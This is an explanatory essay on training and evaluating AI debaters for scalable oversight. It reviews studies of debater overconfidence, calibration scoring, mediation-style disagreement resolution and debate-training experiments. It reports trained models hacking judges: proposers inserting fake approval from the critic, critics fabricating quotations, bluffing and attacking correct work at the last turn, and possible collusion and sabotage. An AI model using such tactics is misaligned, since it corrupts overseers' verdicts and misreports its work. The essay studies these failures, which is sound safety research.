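| Version | Mean bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
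|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In debates between different models, their final bets added up to nearly 167% on average. A debater may have good reason to grow more confident, such as a weak opening from its opponent, but the opponent should then grow less confident. If the models had learned from the exchange, their average confidence would have fallen from 73% towards 50%.

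In debates between different models, confidence rose by a statistically significant amount in nine of the ten models. Gemma 3 27B went from 67.5% to 88.3% and QwQ-32B from 78.8% to 92.8%. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell slightly from 65.4% to 64.0%.

Telling the models that the odds were even greatly reduced the rise in their confidence. QwQ-32B's average bet against a copy of itself rose from 70.8% to 88.4% in the ordinary version, but began and ended at 50.4% when the prompt stated the odds. With the same prompt, o3-mini bet exactly 50% after every opening and closing speech. The average bet across the models still rose by seven points, and about half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max. They opened at 36% and 43% and finished at 54% and 62%, so part of the rise corrected bets that had been too low.

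Prasad and Nguyen also asked models to think through why the opponent could win. This cut the rise in confidence when models debated copies of themselves from 11.1 points to 3.1, though their average confidence at the end was still 70%. Telling the models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when they were actually facing a copy, reduced the rise to 6.7 points. Asking the models to think of objections themselves evidently moderated their confidence more than hearing a critic's objections did.

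### Reasoning that does not match the bet

Some models bet more than their private reasoning supported. One called its debate "very close" but bet above 50 to "show how confident I am". Another reasoned that its copy would bet a high amount, so it should bet the maximum.

To see how often bets did not match the reasoning behind them, Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the two. It classed 3.1% of bets as too high for the reasoning in debates between different models, and 10% to 12% in the three versions with copies. The comparison is most reliable where the reasoning contained a number, which it did in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. In those cases, the bet was too high or too low 9.4% of the time between different models, 17.6% between copies, 15.9% between copies that knew the odds were even, and 20.4% between copies whose bets were public.

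Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models adjusted their public bets strategically, because the mismatch was 20.4% when the reasoning contained a number and only 8.8% when it did not. But private bets between copies show a similar pattern, at 17.6% and about 10%, and the average public bet was almost the same as the average private one, so making the bets public may have had little effect. The prompt printed for the public version also tells the models that their chance of winning is 50%, although the results tables list it as a version without that information.

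The bets may not have been direct estimates of the probability of winning. The instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash describe a game in which each debater starts with 100 tokens, loses its stake if it loses the debate, and otherwise collects both stakes. If a win gains the amount staked, a debater trying to win the most tokens should bet everything when it is more than 50% sure of winning and nothing when it is less sure. Most of the bets look more like probabilities than all-or-nothing stakes, but the model that bet the maximum gave "the max dividend" as its aim.

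### Confidence in winning and confidence in a claim

A bet on winning is a prediction about the judge's decision. The coding system might be 90% sure of beating a weak critic but only 60% sure that its module is correct. If the critic then makes a poor objection, the system can reasonably raise the first figure without raising the second. Prasad and Nguyen did not measure whether the claims in the speeches grew stronger, so a rising bet does not by itself show that a debater escalated its claims. It does show that the models misjudged how the argument was going, and a debater that thinks it is winning has little reason to retreat from its claims.

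Policy motions also have no known correct answers. A panel of six AI judges decided the debates between different models, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of them and favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7%. Prasad and Nguyen therefore did not rely on these verdicts. Their result rests on the fact that both sides of a debate cannot be likely to win, so it shows that the debaters were overconfident as a group but not which one was overconfident in a given debate.

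The format may also have raised the bets. The rebuttal instructions included a section headed "Why We Win", and the closing speech instructions asked for gaps in the opponent's case and reasons why any lost points did not matter. Each model bet just after writing its speech and before reading its opponent's speech from that round. A careful debater would assume that the unseen speech was about as good as its own, but the models may have considered only the arguments they had seen. That would also explain why asking them for the opponent's best case helped. Having the models bet after reading both speeches would test this.

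Nobody had trained these models by debate, and no reward depended on the verdict. With such training, a model that often lost after betting 90% might learn to bet less, or it might learn to argue better and stay as overconfident. The experiment can't show which would happen, but it does show that without such training, facing an opponent did not restrain these models' confidence. These models are also much less capable than those of 2026, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones.

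### Confidence when the answer is known

Researchers can test calibration directly by using questions with known answers. Most of the evidence comes from cooperative discussions in which nobody gains by winning, so it is relevant to how models handle disagreement but not to how a reward for winning affects them.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested groups of identical models on judging whether a source supports a statement. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time. Discussion made confidence a slightly better guide to correctness. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time in round one and 60.6% in round two,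 compared with 50% by chance.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models discussed questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer did not become less confident, and one that changed its mind usually became much more confident in its new answer. Earlier studies had also found language models to be systematically overconfident. Yet in 577 cases, these discussions corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. An overconfident model can therefore give way to a good argument, even if its stated confidence is a poor sign of whether it should.

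A judge who trusted the more confident side would often be misled. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that when two models disagreed, their raw confidence scores often failed to show which one was right. Rescaling the scores to match past accuracy did not reliably improve the final answers.

Judges can become overconfident too. In one test by Carro and colleagues, Qwen judges were given instructions containing a false belief. After a debate, their confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3, while their accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%. If a debater learned from such a judge, the judge would confirm its confident claims whenever they matched the false belief.

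### Why a reward for winning does not produce calibration

Suppose the coding system internally assigns a 70% chance to its module being correct. A debate reward depends on what the judge ends up believing, not on the system's own estimate. If saying "90%" convinces the judge more than saying "70%", the system gets a higher reward for saying "90%", whether or not the module works. The only deterrent is the risk of a successful objection, and overconfidence is hard to expose.

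In their human debates, Michael and colleagues gave each debater a logarithmic reward based on the judge's probability for the answer that debater had to defend, so a higher probability was always better for the debater. A logarithmic score encourages a forecaster to be honest when it compares the forecaster's own probability with the truth. This reward made no such comparison, so it did not test the debaters' honesty.

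The Brier score, the squared error that Guan and Hou used to train their estimator, works differently. If the system states a probability *c* and the module turns out to be correct, the penalty is (1 − *c*)². If the module is faulty, the penalty is *c*². For a system that believes the probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever the system says, and the second is zero only when the system states what it believes. The table shows this for a system that believes 70%, along with what it would gain on average by betting the same number of tokens at even odds.

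| Stated confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if faulty | Expected penalty | Expected gain from an even-money bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20 tokens |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 28 tokens |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 36 tokens |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 40 tokens |

Saying 90% while believing 70% therefore costs 0.04 in expectation, and so does understating the figure as 50%. The even-money bet rewards every increase.

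It might seem enough to add the squared-error penalty to the ordinary debate reward, but a debater would then still exaggerate a little. Suppose each extra point of stated confidence raises the judge's belief by *k* points, the debater's reward equals that belief, and the designers give the penalty a weight λ. The debater does best by stating

*c* = *p* + *k*/(2λ),

or 100% if that is lower. With *k* = 0.2 and λ = 1, a system that believes 70% says 80%. With λ = 5 it says 72%. These figures are invented, but the formula shows that a heavier penalty shrinks the exaggeration without removing it. Designers could remove it by keeping the stated probability from the judge, who would then lose a useful piece of information.

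*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models for cooperative debate, with a reward that combines adjustable weights for correct answers and calibrated confidence. This method requires knowing the right answers. Debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them, so designers would have to train calibration on questions they can check and hope that the calibration carries over.

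They could instead score the stated probability against the judge's verdict, which is always available. That would discourage the overconfidence that Prasad and Nguyen found, because a model that claimed an 83% chance of winning but won only half its debates would score poorly. But it would make the debater honest only about its chance of winning, not about whether its claim is true. A system facing a gullible judge could truthfully say it had a 95% chance of winning with a false answer.

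Any such score also needs a number that reports what the debater believes. A speech for an assigned side doesn't report that, so the debater would have to state separately how likely it thinks its side is to be right, and be free to put the probability below 50%. The score would still not cover the speech itself, including any forceful language the debater had learned in training.

### Letting the two sides change their minds

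Another way to remove the reward for persuasion is to stop asking the models to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure adapted from human mediation.

1. Two expert models answer a question independently. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and exactly one is right.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every point of conflict and says whose argument on that point is stronger, its own or the other's, or whether they tie.
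3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, gives its revised reasoning, and states low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns and stop when they agree.
5. A weaker model reads the final positions and decides.

In the debate version, both experts had to defend their first answers for five rounds. Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The 620 cases came from three sets of very difficult multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy.

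| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It also won in 11 of 12 after the researchers randomly dropped questions until each expert was right about half the time. Debate did badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Debate was even less accurate than double consultancy, in which the experts could not reply to each other, so rebuttal did not help these judges.

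When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended almost entirely on the experts and is weaker evidence about careful judging than it may seem. Always taking the stronger expert's first answer would have been slightly more accurate overall, if the judge had known which expert was stronger. Only GLM and Kimi did better than this by talking. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but fell behind by about three points for stronger judges, which could apparently make more use of a debate.

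Removing the contest made the models willing to back down, but GPT-4o did so almost regardless of whether its answer was right. The published frequencies imply that it gave up about 86% of its right answers and about 87% of its wrong ones. Kimi was more selective, giving up about 27% of its right answers and about 48% of its wrong ones.

The models' stated confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%, and calculated the squared error. They describe the experts as well calibrated when they ended a turn with the right answer, with errors of around 0.1, and badly calibrated when they ended with the wrong one, with errors of around 0.5. But a model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, and the figures for GLM and Kimi are close to that. Averaged over all their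 moves, the four experts' errors were between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "medium".

Jiang and colleagues prove that if neither expert's squared error at the end exceeds β, both hold the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β. This lower bound falls to zero when β reaches 0.125, about half the error the experts showed across their moves. The method's gain over debate in the experiment must therefore have come from the models' willingness to follow good arguments, not their calibration.

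In one published example, an opponent exposed the missing support for GPT-4o's claim but did not get GPT-4o to withdraw it. The task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to pick the right intermediate result. GPT-4o defended 6, which is 3 + 3. Arguing alone as a consultant, it first called the 6 crucial and by the third round claimed that its calculation made the option "evident", though it never made 24 from all four numbers. In the debate, Claude gave a complete solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7, and pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation used only three of the numbers. GPT-4o admitted that the solution was valid but kept calling 6 pivotal to the end, as its assigned side required. The judge chose the right answer in both the consultancy and the debate.

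Disagreement resolution would have let GPT-4o withdraw, but it offers less protection against a model that would not withdraw when given the chance. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a dishonest model would be as much a problem for their method as for debate. They also tested the method only on models that had already been trained. If training rewarded experts whenever the judge accepted their answer, a judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer would reward them for agreeing. Two models could then earn the reward by settling on the same unsupported claim, and neither would have an incentive to object.

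## What training to win does to unsupported claims

Most of the debaters described so far were already trained models following a prompt. They had never lost reward for overstating a claim, so they had no chance to learn to avoid it.

The first attempts to train debaters used the hidden stories from QuALITY and assigned each debater an answer to defend. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer. The reward for each argument was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. The judge, also a language model, learned from the correct answers during training. After 50 steps it was right on 77.7% of 500 held-out questions, up from 73.1%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

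The debaters became more persuasive, but the rise in judge accuracy is mainly evidence about the effect of training judges. Each accuracy figure averages over weaker and stronger debaters, and stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The design was also closer to double consultancy than to debate, because the debaters never saw each other's arguments. They were kept separate because earlier models had been poor at replying to an opponent.

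*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the 2024 study that introduced double consultancy, reported that judges became more accurate when debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade them. But this study also assigned the sides, so it could not show whether training leads a model to choose answers it can support. Researchers have to let the model give its own answer to test that.

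### Training a proposer with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to win debates about math problems. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where those answers determined the reward.

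| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and a perfect one. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they concede that this is too high because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

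Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy declined as training continued, though its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps.

### Measuring whether the judge still follows the truth

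To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the right answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* is the number of right solutions the judge approves, and *FN* is the number of right solutions it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right.

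The following invented figures show what it can reveal. In each row, the proposer submits 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| State of the judge | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Hacked by the critic | 35 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

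In the second row, the proposer earns more reward than before but solves no more problems. The coefficient falls in both kinds of hacking, so it can also reveal a critic that persuades the judge to reject good work.

In the DeepMind experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the proposer had no opponent and stayed stable for much longer when it had one. But the comparison is not quite even, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, so the opponent may not account for the whole delay. Their experiments with a weaker judge are more convincing on this point, because one form of debate held up better than another.

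The researchers also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later stages of training. Proposers improved for roughly the first 40% of training and critics for the first 25%, after which neither improved consistently. They found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which critics forget how to expose lies and lying starts to win debates again.

### How the unopposed proposer won

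Without a critic, the proposer learned to write as though its work had already passed review. It used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also inserted comments attributed to the judge and to Bob, the prompts' name for the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training, and in almost all after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

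One of the published transcripts is about a secretary's pile of letters. A boss delivers nine letters in order during the day and puts each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch.

The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, which gives 2⁷, or 128, orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

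After reaching 128, the proposer kept repeating its argument. It wrote that Bob confirmed each step and found no flaws, and that the judge called the logic clean. It then added "Confident. I'm right. Easy derivation." The actual judge accepted the assumption about letter 9 and approved the answer. Although the solution is a single turn, the proposer's stated confidence grew while its evidence stayed the same, which is the main feature of escalation.

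The transcript also shows that the threat of an opponent was not enough. Kenton and colleagues print a solution prompt that warns the proposer that Bob will look for any possible error. The unopposed proposer appears to have received the same warning, since it wrote Bob's lines itself. It never faced a critic during training, and it learned to write harmless criticism for Bob.

### What the critic learned

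When a real critic was present, the proposer did not develop the same hacking behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two tactics. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

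This argument for debate depends on critics exposing gaps between claim and evidence, and one successful critique did so. The proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression that depends on a quantity *E*. It showed that *E* could not be below about 3.62, then calculated its answer as if *E* could reach that lower limit. The critic replied that *E* could not reach it, because the three quantities that make up *E* would then have to be solutions of an equation with only one real solution. The judge worked through the equation, agreed, and ruled against the proposer.

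In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic still claimed there was an "outcome-changing error", accusing the proposer of contradicting itself about a special case. The judge recalculated both solutions and the special case, found nothing wrong, and approved the answer.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By late training it rarely did, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct work, because the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. Kenton and colleagues found the same behaviour when they instead told the critic to present the strongest evidence against every solution.

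### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

These critics faced a judge that could reason at length. Kenton and colleagues then disabled the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, the judge could rarely solve a problem by itself and had to rely much more on what the debaters told it.

The critic became much less honest. It mostly bluffed, either by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or by falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. It also used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. The researchers do not report how often the critic did any of this. A program that checked quotations, like the one in the story experiments, would have stopped the invented ones, because the proposer's solution was in the transcript.

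With the weakened judge, both the judge's agreement with the truth and the proposer's accuracy held up best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, since one critique had already kept it reliable.

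But the replies got worse. The proposer used bold type and capitals too, and made accusations against the critic. In one debate, the critic had only asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative, without alleging a mistake. The proposer answered that the critic had misrepresented its argument and that the critique was "baseless". The proposer's mathematics was sound, so the judge reached the right verdict.

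In its rebuttals, a trained debater became more forceful from one turn to the next, the form of escalation an opponent can do least about. But the first answers were more accurate than without the rebuttal. A system can therefore learn to solve problems better and argue about them less honestly in the same training run.

### What the word limits bought

The results with the normal judge also depended on a length limit on critiques, which is unrelated to whether they are true. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

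Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

A length limit also shortens good objections. The critique about the unattainable minimum took only about 70 words, but explaining a subtle error in a long argument might take several paragraphs, which the judge would never see. Rebuttals are limited too, and showing that an objection is false often takes longer than making it. The researchers consider finding a less restrictive way to balance the game an important problem for future work.

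Other changes were less successful. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than the ordinary method without a critic. Making the proposer number its steps lowered its peak accuracy and was followed by a steep decline. In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

### The same game with a different outcome for the judge

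Another team trained smaller open models to debate mathematics at about the same time. The proposer and critic were versions of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model had already largely mastered this collection, and they think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason.

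The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer with no critic and that of a proposer rewarded for right answers, as the team had expected. But in the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, as it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

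The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whatever its quality. In the longer game, it often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The team called these habits the spurious-critique and back-stab strategies. When the debaters' own base model was the judge, the same change was slower and less extreme, although this judge could at first tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

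The published curves come from only one random seed. The team had also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic, and had not run enough comparisons to say which part of the game helped. The team presented the result as a sign that debate training can work, and judge hacking as perhaps the more important observation.

Proposers can improve while the judge gets worse because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack everything, the judge approves 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Both kinds earn less reward on average, but right solutions still earn 0.3 more than wrong ones, so training still favors right solutions. This advantage disappears only if the critic's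 attacks succeed equally often against both. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, also points out that the judge's signal has to be informative on average, but the judge need not become more accurate.

Likewise, a harsh critic can still teach a system to avoid unsupported claims if the critic hurts those claims more than supported ones. The earlier deterrence calculation depended on this difference. But the verdicts of a judge that rejects 60% of correct solutions would be a poor guide to whether a solution is correct.

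### The critic's incentives

Both experiments gave the critic the one-sided reward that makes spurious critiques worthwhile. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge accepts a baseless objection to it one time in ten. The critic would earn nothing by conceding and 0.1 on average by objecting. Training on this reward should therefore teach the critic to object even when it recognizes that a solution is correct, unless the judge never accepts baseless objections, because a rejected objection scores no worse than a concession.

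Kenton and colleagues say that debate may be working correctly even when the critic lies, because the aim is a good first answer from the proposer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a solution should be convincing enough to survive a hostile and unfair review. However, they admit that the critics they trained did not live up to the comparison, because besides raising specific objections they made many silly attempts to sway the judge, such as demanding a verdict because of a "catastrophic" flaw.

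An alternative is to reward the critic for correct verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tested this using known answers to set the reward, without training the proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Developers also can't use this reward on questions whose answers nobody knows.

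The critic also benefits from speaking after it has seen the proposer's solution. It can choose whichever objection is likely to work, while the proposer has to prepare for all of them. If the critic also has the last word, nobody can expose its bluffs. Giving the proposer a final rebuttal shifts this advantage to the proposer, which helped when the DeepMind judge was weak.

The team that trained the Qwen models suggested two remedies but had not tested either. One is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer identifies a critique as spurious. Somebody would still have to decide whether the proposer was right, and if the same judge decides, the proposer would have a reason to call every critique spurious. The other is to have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, which would prevent the critic's late attacks but let both sides exaggerate without being challenged.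 Kenton and colleagues suggest trying different protocols or adding rules to the judge's prompt. The Qwen team did not know whether such patches would together make the game robust or whether each would be followed by a subtler failure.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Because training runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute for them in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500 each time. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and gave a probability that the solution was right.

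The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player always drew several texts at random and used the one that served it best. This is called best-of-*n* selection. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, the probability that a proposer drawing *n* of them (with replacement) ends up using it is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected in 10 draws, compared with 2% in a single draw. The researchers can raise *n* separately for the proposer and the critic to see which player's extra draws change the result.

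The experiments used 28 questions, made up of programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge favored made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed that loss of accuracy and also reduced judge hacking on the theorems. A rebuttal further raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the theorems, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

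Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to the proposer's accuracy compared with using an ordinary critic told to attack. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the harshest ones made little difference except in programming debates with rebuttals. Averaging may help because a bluff that persuades the judge in one critique is unlikely to appear in all the others.

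This conflicts with the DeepMind finding that a fixed critic was no better than none. A plausible explanation is that the proposer was under different amounts of pressure in the two studies. Choosing the best of ten solutions can only find mistakes that happen to get past the critic, whereas a long training run can teach a proposer which mistakes a fixed critic always misses. Selection is also done separately for each question, so it can't find a trick that works on every question. The DeepMind tests of fixed critics were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's sample of questions was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The disagreement matters for deterrence because a fixed critic isn't trained to win and so doesn't learn to bluff.

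An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how selection can favour an unsupported objection. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. The proposer had a 59% chance of winning against a critique that failed to find a counterexample, and no chance against one that gave a counterexample. The researchers say the second critique successfully computed its counterexample.

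The critic chose a case with a central point and two outer points. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critic said the true figure is 4, but it is 5. The walk takes one step to reach an outer point. Each attempt to reach the other outer point then takes two steps, one back to the centre and one in a random direction, and succeeds half the time, so the walk needs four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but its evidence was wrong. A judge who didn't check the sum would have rewarded the critic for a false figure stated confidently.

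### Different lessons for proposers and critics

The results for proposers are encouraging. In both training experiments, those trained with a critic gave more right answers than those trained against the same weak judge alone, although the difference disappeared with the stronger Qwen judge. At DeepMind, the opponent also kept the proposer from adopting the most blatant tricks that the proposer trained without an opponent used. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide the error. These proposers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

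It is less certain that proposers learned to claim only what they could support, because neither experiment counted unsupported claims. The DeepMind judge ruled only on the final answer, so even after the critic exposed a gap in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right, which is harder than confirming the gap. A proposer could therefore present a correct guess as a proof without being penalized, which may be why shortcuts survived training.

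During training, critics became better at finding real gaps, but they also stopped conceding and raised objections they could not support. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to mislead a weakened judge, and these critics kept inventing errors throughout training because it worked. Developers may be willing to accept unsupported objections in the proposed use of debate as a training method, but such objections would defeat the purpose if developers wanted to read the critiques or rely on the judge's verdicts.

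Critics seem to overstate less when the judge checks what they say. The judge that could reason at length rejected most quibbles, while the one that could not check the debaters' claims rewarded bluffs. Nobody has yet shown that a judge can still check claims when both debaters are far more capable than it is.

### With no opponent present

After training, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Their accuracy figures are for that first answer, which the proposer writes before it sees any critique, so the improvement doesn't depend on receiving an actual critique each time. But they tested the proposer on new problems of the same kind as those in training, with a prompt that mentions an opponent.

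Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
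- Doing well in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The work it does can tolerate some errors.

The 2026 experiments make the second claim harder to accept in its simple form. At DeepMind, one network played both the answerer and the critic. It became good at the game, but good play was compatible with giving honest answers and still fabricating quotations as a critic facing a weak judge. Anyone making the safety case would have to show that the network's dishonesty as a critic does not carry over into its answers.

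That may be difficult. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model that earns reward by misbehaving may generalise from it and come to act as if the ends justify the means. The same worry should apply to a model that earns reward by bluffing as a critic. In a separate comparison, they found that what models learn about pleasing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than what they learn about mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next. Nobody has tested whether bluffing carries over from the critic's role to the proposer's.

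For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during deployment. The unopposed DeepMind proposer shows why the form of that training matters. It was warned about a critic but never faced one, and it learned from its rewards to write the critic's approval itself. A debate-trained system that kept learning from a judge alone might lose its restraint in the same way. A system that stopped learning would not face that pressure, but its training would not guarantee the same behavior on unfamiliar work.

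Developers could keep discouraging unsupported claims without debating every answer. Suppose they choose one answer in ten at random, debate it in full and train only on those debates. The other nine receive no reward either way, so overstating brings no more reward than it did in the original training. This works only if the system can't predict which answers will face a critic. If it can, it may learn to overstate only in the others. The critic must also still be trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that systems that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and they hope to prevent this by starting debate training before models develop a tendency to collude.
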